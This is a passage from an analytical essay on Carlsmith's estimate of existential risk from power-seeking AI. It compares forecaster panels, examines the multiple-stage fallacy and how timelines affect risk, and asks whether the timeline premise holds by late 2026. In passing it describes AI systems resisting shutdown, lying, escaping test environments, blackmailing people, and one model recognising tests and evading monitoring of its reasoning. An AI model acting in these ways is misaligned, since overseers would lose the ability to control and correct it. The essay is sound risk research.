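Carlsmith's 2021 estimate would have doubled to 10.3% if he had adopted only the superforecasters' final credences for the first three premises, and fallen to 0.1% if he had adopted only those for the last three. Lowering the credence for disempowerment from 40% to 5% makes the largest difference, dividing the total by eight. The lower credences for high-impact failures and catastrophe divide it by 2.6 and 2.4 respectively.

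The 40% for the last premise is surprisingly low, since that premise assumes AI systems have already permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to forecasters on this premise because he considered it largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. The low figure explains only part of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. If his 95% replaces their 40%, their medians multiply to 0.5%, still about a tenth of his estimate.

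The May 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, although the median final figure was 1%. This can happen even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge an argument with two steps. One gives 10% to both, another gives 10% and then 90%, and the third gives 90% and then 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But the three final figures are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

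Some superforecasters, however, gave final figures far above the product of their six credences. In September 2022, one gave 15% when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when it was 0.007%. They may have thought the premises left out most of the risk, or they may have judged the later premises without fully assuming the earlier ones. The questionnaire included a new question about the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of getting too low a probability by splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying. It asked forecasters whether the product differed much from the probability they would have given directly.

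Between the two rounds, the median estimate for the timeline premise rose by 12.5 points, while the median for disempowerment fell by more than half. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, which may explain the rise in the timeline estimate. But new forecasters had also joined, so the medians don't show how much any individual changed their mind.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed with one another

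The September 2022 answers also varied much more on the later premises than on timelines. The next table gives the ratio between the highest and lowest answers to each question, after excluding the five highest and five lowest.

| | Remaining range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 35% to 90% | 2.6 |
| 2. Incentives | 70% to 95% | 1.4 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% to 70% | 1.8 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 5% to 50% | 10 |
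| 5. Disempowerment | 1% to 29% | 29 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 20% to 98% | 4.9 |

The timeline premise was the most divisive among the invited reviewers once the extremes were excluded, but in this panel it ranks fourth. For example, two superforecasters gave it similar probabilities, 85% and 91.5%, yet their final figures were 12% and 0.1%. The first was certain that misaligned systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage if the earlier premises held, while the second put the probability of that at about 1 in 1,900.

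Timelines still made a difference to some individual estimates. Seven of the 21 forecasters gave the premise 35% or less, and one gave it 5%. But even if that forecaster had been certain of the premise, their final estimate would have risen only from 0.1% to about 2%.

### APS systems and AGI

The superforecasters were much less confident about AGI than about APS systems. In the same project, Good Judgment asked them when AGI would exist, and their median probabilities in May 2023 were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave APS systems 80% by 2070.

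The two figures can both be right, since an APS system needs to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith accepted this but wasn't sure that the difference in definitions justified such a large gap. One superforecaster gave two answers to every question because they saw two ways to understand "strategic awareness", which is part of the APS definition. Carlsmith averaged the two answers for the public results.

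Superforecasters in another project gave AGI an even lower probability. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070 in a survey after the tournament. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI systems that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would.

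The same forecasters gave very different answers about other kinds of advanced AI:

| Event | Panel | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | Good Judgment | 80% |
| One AI system passes four set tests by 2060 | Tournament | 50% |
| AGI exists by 2070 | Good Judgment | 40% |
| AI can replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect, by 2070 | Tournament survey | 13% |
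| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | Tournament survey | 3.8% |

The four tests required an AI system to pass for human during a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. A system could pass all four without being able to replace human workers and without having objectives of its own, so passing them is not a good substitute for the timeline premise.

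Indirect methods gave higher probabilities. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' views on computing costs, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* describes a similar exercise with a newer model from Epoch AI, which gave 53%. The superforecasters never endorsed either model, and the models define transformative AI differently from the question that produced the 3.8% figure. Still, a reader who saw only one of these numbers could be badly misled about what the superforecasters thought.

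Some of their answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, which in 2022 meant by 2072. Their median probability of growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar notes that the survey, unlike the tournament, did not reward accuracy or let people work together.

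Different definitions may not explain the whole difference between the 13% and 40% estimates for AGI. Good Judgment's forecasters had discussed the question as a team, and they gave their final answers after GPT-4 came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026, superforecasters on another panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. That panel's definition covered only non-physical work, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

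Carlsmith's 65% is for APS systems, while the 13% is for AGI, a higher threshold. Replacing the 65% with 13% would cut his final figure to about 1%, but it would wrongly leave the conditional risk unchanged, since the risk is probably higher given AGI than given weaker APS systems. Suppose a reader gives APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance, thinks only AGI could disempower humanity, and puts the total risk at 4%. Their risk is then 5% given APS systems and 10% given AGI. Multiplying the 40% for AGI by the 5% for APS systems would give 2%, half their actual total.

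### Forecasts that assume AGI arrives

Tournament participants also estimated the risk on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. This gives a direct test of how much their disagreement depended on timelines. Hadshar reports these medians for the people who answered the later survey:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
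| AI causes human extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070, so their long timelines had lowered it considerably. But the experts' estimate tripled under the same assumption, so it was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The gap narrowed about as much as the timeline forecasts would suggest, since the experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave it 13%.

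Extending the deadline to 2200 reduced the difference much further, to a factor of 2.3. Many superforecasters apparently expected any catastrophe to come long after AGI. The six-premise estimate counts only catastrophes by 2070, so it would leave out most of that risk.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. For its main forecasts, the tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, whereas the disempowerment premise could be true without anyone dying. Some forecasters argued that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in very remote places. That is a reason to doubt extinction, but those survivors wouldn't necessarily keep any power over the future.

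Good Judgment asked a broader question, covering extinction and any other drastic loss of humanity's future potential if people lose control of AGI. Its superforecasters gave this a 6% chance by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. This isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9%, which starts from a lower threshold and allows only until 2070. A better comparison is the superforecasters' final figure of 1% divided by their 80% for the timeline premise, which gives a conditional risk of about 1.3%.

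Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, was much more worried. In 2022, 11 of its members gave a combined estimate of 38% for existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI by 2070. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. The estimates cover any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse, so they should be somewhat higher than estimates for loss of control alone.

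Samotsvety also expected AGI sooner than Good Judgment's panel did. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, while the panel gave 12% by 2043. Their estimates for 2100 were closer, at 73% and 60%. The two groups disagreed much more about how dangerous AGI would be than about whether it would arrive this century.

Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. Almost all put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, close to the 5.4% implied by his 2021 numbers. Lifland, one of the twelve invited reviewers, helped start the group, so its forecasts are not fully independent of the reviews. Its members also had closer ties than most forecasters to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. The five who hadn't been heavily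 involved in the movement before joining gave 23% instead of 38%. That suggests the group's makeup raised its estimate, but five people are too few to say by how much.

Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked about this large gap. Someone replied that the tournament had a larger sample and rewarded good forecasts, and guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology. The questions also differ, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity.

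Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100 among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. People who understand others' views may be better forecasters in general. But superforecasters may instead have predicted one another well because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts.

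In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether he should lower his own 33% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. One of his doubts was that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before and might not have absorbed them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions.

### What divided the concerned and the sceptical

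In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in which people who disagreed about AI risk could discuss it at length. It recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the study can't show how common such disagreement is, but it can help explain why people disagree.

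In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in which sceptics and concerned participants read about AI risk, debated online, and met in pairs for video calls where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Estimates changed little: the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Both groups could explain the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement.

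The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was very likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the concerned group 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. That definition is more demanding in most ways than Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability, although it doesn't require planning or strategic awareness.

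The two groups did disagree about how soon AI would transform the world. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The concerned group's median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Disagreements about "timelines" can therefore be about when people could build a dangerous kind of system or about how long it would then take before AI could displace humans. The timeline premise covers only the first, and a sceptic may accept an early date for it and still expect the second to take centuries. In Carlsmith's argument, that expectation lowers the credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment, since both must happen by 2070. It would help explain why Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 80% for timelines and only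 5% for disempowerment, though they were a different group and may have had other reasons.

The sceptics expected a long delay partly because AI might remain unable to do a few important tasks, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need advanced robots to gain control of physical resources. The concerned group replied that AI systems could act through computer networks, or bribe or blackmail people into acting for them. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, so powerful systems might quickly become far more capable than people.

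Another reason was that people might build powerful AI without widely deploying it, because of the cost or a collective decision. The sceptics gave this about a 20% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%. Such a world would satisfy Carlsmith's timeline premise if the AI systems also planned and understood power, but the damage described in premise 4 might never happen.

Some of the disagreement disappears over a longer period. The study asked about a set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in human well-being. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed about the dates:

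| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have, so dates explain only part of the difference between them. Sceptics thought dangerous goals were possible but saw no convincing reason to expect them. They thought a system indifferent to people might have no reason to harm anyone, and that deception and violence have drawbacks for the system using them. Concerned participants thought even a system with a limited goal might seek resources and resist being switched off. They also expected that somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that safer systems might be too restricted to stop it.

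Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Averaged over both possible answers, the effect of learning the answer would be to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

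Concerned and sceptical participants disagreed strongly about the pace of AI progress, but neither group would change its estimate of the risk much if it saw rapid progress. One question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked. A typical concerned participant gave this a 75% chance, and a typical sceptic gave it 10%. If it happened, the concerned participant would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 9% to 10%, and the sceptic from 0.1% to 0.12%.

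Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would reach 5%, while for the concerned group it was whether several alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Most of the sceptics said such a change among alignment researchers wouldn't affect their views at all.

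The groups also had different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments in general or only about AI, and suggested that in the second case they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

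### Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing Good Judgment's results, but he didn't move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. In his 2023 post, he said their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much. He was also unsure how much to trust their numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already accounted for the fact that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

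This last reason limits how much he should update, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him less worried. Suppose his estimate was 12%, and he thought there was a 25% chance that the superforecasters would agree with him, which would raise it to 15%. Their disagreement should then lower it to 11%, because

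0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 11% = 12%.

These numbers are only an illustration, since Carlsmith made no such forecast beforehand. He thought he would have considered it more likely than not that the superforecasters would give lower estimates, so the result should change his view less than a surprising one would.

Investors and academic economists also seemed to think explosive economic growth from AI was less likely than he did. This, together with the superforecasters' low estimates in both projects, made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

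He also found the written arguments unpersuasive, but that is a weaker reason to discount the numbers. As he acknowledged, forecasters may agree about which considerations matter and still give them different weights. Good forecasters may choose those weights better than other people do, even if they can't explain how. But their record comes mainly from questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to estimating the chance that AI will disempower humanity by 2070.

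## Can the timeline premise be separated from the other five?

Carlsmith can multiply his credence in the timeline premise by the other five even if those premises depend on it, because the later credences are conditional on it. Changing only the timeline credence is more error-prone, because the 7.9% conditional risk is an average over all the years in which APS systems might first become feasible. People who give the timeline premise more than 65% usually also expect the systems sooner, so if the danger depends on the date, they need a different conditional risk too.

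Year by year, the calculation is

final figure = Σ P(t) × R(t)

where P(t) is the probability that APS systems first become feasible in year t, and R(t) is the probability of catastrophe by 2070 if they do. The timeline credence is the sum of the P(t) alone. Two readers can therefore agree on 65%, and agree about the danger for any given year of arrival, but reach different final figures because one expects the systems in the 2030s and the other in the 2060s.

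### Two effects of an earlier date

The 2070 deadline by itself raises the estimated risk from systems that become feasible early, because they have more time to cause a catastrophe before it. Suppose each year after APS systems become feasible brings a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, whatever the date. The risk by 2070 is then about 11% if they become feasible in 2030 and about 3% if they become feasible in 2060, even though alignment is equally hard in both cases. A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, but the risk by 2070 also tends to be higher for earlier systems in any model where a catastrophe takes time to develop. Readers who care about catastrophes at any date can ignore this effect, since it comes entirely from Carlsmith's choice of 2070 as the cutoff.

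An earlier date may also leave people less prepared. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult if developers keep selecting systems by their behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. He added that 50 years is a long time to make progress on this, but someone who expects APS systems in 2030 can't count on having that long. Systems that arrive early are also more likely to come from methods close to the machine learning of 2021, the setting that worried him most.

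Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that most of his probability of survival came from humanity having more time than he expected, and that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. His credences for the three-premise version leave about a 23% chance of escaping catastrophe by that route, and 15 of those percentage points come from the timeline premise being false.

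Carlsmith saw less of a connection. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that how easy alignment is in absolute terms seems mostly unrelated to when the systems arrive. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the alignment-difficulty premise independent of the date. The premise seems to be about how hard safe systems will be to build with the knowledge people have by then, and that knowledge takes time to accumulate.

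Beliefs about timelines and alignment can also be connected even if the facts are unrelated. Carlsmith's best candidate for such a link was that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. If APS systems arrived early, as Yudkowsky expected, that would be some reason to take his pessimism about alignment more seriously.

### Why an earlier date might be safer

Weaker systems may misbehave before dangerous ones exist. Carlsmith expected people to see and correct some unintended power-seeking in comparatively weak systems, such as attempts to lie, break out of a test environment or get unauthorised access to resources. He thought it was better for these warnings to come early, because a weak system is easier to control and people have more time to work out what went wrong.

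The time between the first warnings and the first highly capable systems is what matters here, and it can be long even if the first APS systems arrive soon. If risk is counted without a deadline, a world where such systems become feasible in 2030 and improve slowly for twenty years could well be safer than one where none exist until 2060 and they then far surpass people within a year.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about when the useful research happens. Soares expects that people will have to solve alignment after one team has a sufficiently capable AGI and before anyone deploys one. He thinks the length of this period, whether three months or three years, matters much less than how well prepared people are when it begins. On this view, every decade of delay is valuable. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to provide relevant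 evidence, with help from weaker AI systems. If he is right, much of the best research can't start until such systems exist, so postponing everything by a decade gains less than a decade of progress.

The date when APS systems arrive also affects how easily they could gain power. Carlsmith thought an AI system could take over automated factories, laboratories and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers, and that much more of the world's infrastructure might be automated by the time APS systems exist. Systems that arrived early would have less automated infrastructure to take over. But they might also face weaker defences, since he expected future societies to be better at detecting and resisting dangerous AI behaviour.

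People may also waste the extra time. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but more than thirty years later the problem was still getting worse. This example equally weakens the case that a later date means better preparation and the case that early warnings help.

Warnings can also mislead. If trainers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems should also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power will fail, so bad behaviour could become rarer without the systems becoming safer.

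An earlier date probably still means a higher risk for the figure that Carlsmith calculated. It leaves more time for a catastrophe before the deadline, which always raises that figure, whereas its effect on preparation could raise or lower it. It is much less clear whether an earlier date raises or lowers the risk over all time.

### A toy example

The next numbers are invented, since Carlsmith didn't say how his 65% was spread over the years or how the danger changed with the date. Suppose half of the 65% falls before 2045 and half between 2045 and 2070. The risk of catastrophe by 2070 is 11% if APS systems become feasible in the earlier period, and 4.8% if they become feasible in the later one. The average is 7.9%, so the example reproduces his conditional risk and his final figure:

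0.325 × 11% + 0.325 × 4.8% ≈ 5.1%

The table keeps the 11% and the 4.8% fixed and changes only beliefs about when, and whether, APS systems become feasible.

| When APS systems become feasible | Timeline credence | Conditional risk | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely before and after 2045 | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Equally likely before and after 2045 | 100% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Before 2045, if at all by 2070 | 65% | 11% | 7.2% |
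| Before 2045 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Between 2045 and 2070 | 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A reader who becomes certain that the systems will arrive before 2045 raises their estimate from 5.1% to 11% without changing their views on alignment at any given date. If the conditional risk stayed fixed, certainty about the timeline premise would raise the estimate only to 7.9%. The increase to 11% is enough to reach Carlsmith's total of May 2022, though he gave a different explanation for raising his estimate. A reader who becomes certain that the systems will arrive after 2045 ends up slightly below 5.1%, even though they are now certain that the timeline premise is true.

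The example could also be reversed, so that early arrival is safer. If early warnings were so valuable that the risk was 4.8% for early arrival and 11% for late arrival, the average would still be 7.9%, and all six of Carlsmith's credences would be the same. Moving all the probability before 2045 would then lower the conditional risk to 4.8%. His published numbers are consistent with both cases, so a reader who substitutes another timeline credence has to decide separately how the date affects the danger.

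### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dependence between premises is also central to the objection that multiplying stages gives too low an answer. Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, described three errors. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists them in a later essay. People may not adjust a stage's probability enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened. They may overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

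Soares's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and argued that Trump was unlikely to win. A candidate who gets through the first few stages has probably shown some strength that will help with the rest, so the later probabilities should be high. Soares thinks the same is true of forecasts about AI. The future usually surprises people, so if the first two stages of someone's forecast come true, that person probably understood something important, and the later stages become more likely too.

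Soares also gave a rough formula. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the probabilities will drift towards 50% and the product towards

1 / 2ⁿ.

If each step has a 50% probability, the product is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, which made Soares suspect that it came mostly from the method of multiplying stages. Kokotajlo also distrusted that method.

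The formula describes Carlsmith's numbers only loosely. His six credences run from 40% to 95%, and their geometric mean is about 61%. If habit had drawn every step towards 50%, his three-premise version should also have come out near 12.5%, but it gave slightly less than the longer one:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 4.6%

The shorter version's product is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer one. Whenever all six premises are true, the three in the shorter version are also true, so the shorter version should be at least as probable. The inconsistency is small and runs in the opposite direction from the one Soares feared. Both products round to 5%, and Carlsmith was trying to keep his answers consistent, so they are only weak evidence that the number of steps had no effect on him.

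Soares found the effect in his own answers. His three credences of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%. When he quickly assigned credences to all six premises, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had expected the longer list to give a lower number, and took the result as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy. His timeline credence was 85% both times, so the whole drop came from splitting the later steps into more premises.

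Carlsmith's shorter version leaves the timeline premise unchanged. Its lower credence for alignment difficulty, 35% instead of 40%, reflects Carlsmith's view that without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. The two versions together imply how much lower he thought the credence would be without those incentives. If x is the probability that safe systems would be much harder to build when there are no strong incentives to build APS systems, then

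0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × x = 35%

and x is 15%.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith didn't think that having many steps was a mistake in itself. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. This requires several unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply the probabilities. For other claims, he thought the skill lay in dividing the problem in ways that match its structure. For example, if Trump's chances depended mostly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a good argument would make that a separate premise.

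He thought the argument about AI had at least two parts, that the systems arrive and that everyone dies as a result, and considered three parts close to the minimum. On this view, the timeline premise is the hardest of the six to merge with the others, because reasonable people can be uncertain about when AI will arrive for reasons mostly unrelated to how dangerous it will be.

Carlsmith accepted part of the objection. He was sympathetic to Soares's doubt that many systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to take over, and said he had been considering changing premise 5 to link the two abilities more closely. Raising that premise from 40% to 60%, for example, would raise the final estimate to 7.7%, almost as high as if the timeline premise were certain. He also named a very fast rise in AI capability and general human incompetence as factors that could make several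 premises true together.

The fallacy bears mainly on the later premises. The timeline premise comes first, so its estimate can't suffer from updating too little on earlier stages. A habit of giving middling answers could have affected the estimate, which is 65%, but even raising it to 100% would increase the final figure only to 7.9%. Changes to the five later premises could raise the figure much more, since their product would be 59% if each were 90%.

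The same is true of a newer estimate that Harms criticises. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and split its argument into five stages. According to Harms, he estimated a 90% chance that people would ever build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods would fail too. He then estimated a 40% chance that people would not stop the systems after near misses, and an 80% chance that the systems would be able to defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6%. Raising the first figure to 100% would increase the result only to 2.9%.

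The blogger had already answered the charge of fallacy. He had explicitly assumed the earlier stages at each step, and he pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't guarantee that anyone has really imagined the condition. He also showed that dividing a forecast into stages carelessly can exaggerate danger. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligence separately in each of the next hundred years. If a forecaster gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that sounds cautious, the number of years alone raises the total chance of catastrophe to 63%.

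### Asking how people stay safe

An argument can also start from the conditions for survival. Carlsmith had already restated his premises in this positive form in an appendix. In one version, the probability is 35% that APS systems don't become feasible, 65% that safe ones aren't much harder to build if they do, and 80% that disaster is avoided if both of those conditions fail. Survival requires only one of the three, so its probability is again about 95%. Soares objected that this leaves the structure unchanged, because catastrophe still requires every step to go wrong, so middling probabilities make survival look likely. Carlsmith replied that he had meant only to correct for the effect of wording, since some people think it virtuous to give low probabilities to whatever claim they are considering.

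Soares offered an argument in which survival requires several conditions to hold at once. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. These weren't his own numbers, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every condition to hold. Timing is also one of the conditions here, so certainty of having 20 years would double the chance of survival to 45%.

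Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% leaves out such cases, just as his own 5% leaves out catastrophes that don't fit his premises, so neither number is a complete estimate of what it seems to measure.

Lifland made a related complaint in his review. He thought people should plan for AI as players of a strategy board game often do, by looking for positions from which they are likely to win. The goal would be a stable situation in which nobody is likely to deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity. One intermediate step might be for the main developers to slow down while less dangerous AI systems watch for misaligned ones and researchers work on alignment.

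He worried that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system, or group of systems, will take over. Readers can easily give a comforting answer and forget how many people may eventually be able to build such systems. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is only 36%. A high probability of disaster can therefore be reasonable even though it feels overconfident.

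Carlsmith agreed that it was important to reach a state in which no one deploys such systems, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought a forecast of reaching a good future was too broad for his purpose, because it would have to include deliberate misuse of AI, disappointing futures without a catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe while still being far from ideal. This seems right, and it answers most of Carlsmith's objection.

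Lifland's complaint affects the timeline premise less than the others, because whether APS systems become feasible doesn't depend on how many developers behave safely. But his framing makes the date more important. A safe arrangement that begins in 2030 has to last forty years to reach 2070, and more developers may become able to break it in that time.

### Catastrophe without APS systems

If AI could disempower humanity without any APS system, the timeline premise would not be a strict gate, and the final figure would not fall to zero with it. Carlsmith acknowledged that systems outside his definition might seek power. To include them, the calculation needs another term:

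total risk = P × 7.9% + (1 − P) × r

A low credence in the timeline premise reduces the total risk less if weaker systems are also dangerous. If the risk by 2070 were 1% even when APS systems did not become feasible by then, the total at Carlsmith's 65% timeline credence would rise only from 5.1% to 5.5%. For a reader who gives the timeline premise 10%, the total would roughly double, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

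For power-seeking, r is probably small. Carlsmith told Soares that the timeline premise was close to a minimum requirement for the argument that AI systems would seek power. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter without making general plans to survive it, and Carlsmith thought some very capable AI systems might be similarly limited. Soares doubted that systems with such limits could have the most dangerous abilities. In his view, any system that can design a complicated machine to do a specific job in the real world is already planning in pursuit of an objective. If he is right, fewer dangerous systems fall outside the APS definition, and the timeline premise is easier to satisfy.

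The premise matters much less for misuse, because people can supply whatever planning and understanding a system lacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no understanding of power, and the people behind it did the planning. A government might similarly use an AI system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but has no objectives of its own, while officials choose the targets and decide when to act. Such a system might become feasible well before an APS system, and it could still let a small group permanently take power from everyone else. Carlsmith deliberately left these cases out, so they don't make his 5% wrong. But replacing his 65% with another timeline credence won't give the total existential risk from AI.

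## Has the timeline premise come true by late 2026?

The timeline premise has probably come true on a lenient reading of Carlsmith's definition. The leading AI systems of late 2026 make and carry out plans, seem to understand a good deal about the people and controls around them, and have beaten human experts at some tasks that can bring power, especially persuasion. A stricter reading requires a system to take over a large and important job, such as scientific research, almost completely. The evidence for that is much weaker, because people in AI companies' own laboratories still choose the goals and correct many of the results.

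The readings differ over how large a "task" has to be, which Carlsmith left open. About 43 years remain before his 2070 deadline, so even a reader who accepts the strict reading has reason to assign the premise a probability well above his 65%.

### Planning and strategic awareness

Of the three APS properties, agentic planning is the easiest to find in current systems. Under Carlsmith's low standard, a system can qualify even if it plans only when given a task, has no long-term objectives, and can't learn or modify itself after training. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next, fits this description. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least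 four such agents at once.

Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Current language models can discuss what would happen if they had more computing power or resisted being switched off, but Carlsmith also required a system to use this knowledge when it plans. Some evidence comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The report found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. A system that can do these things must have some model of its overseers.

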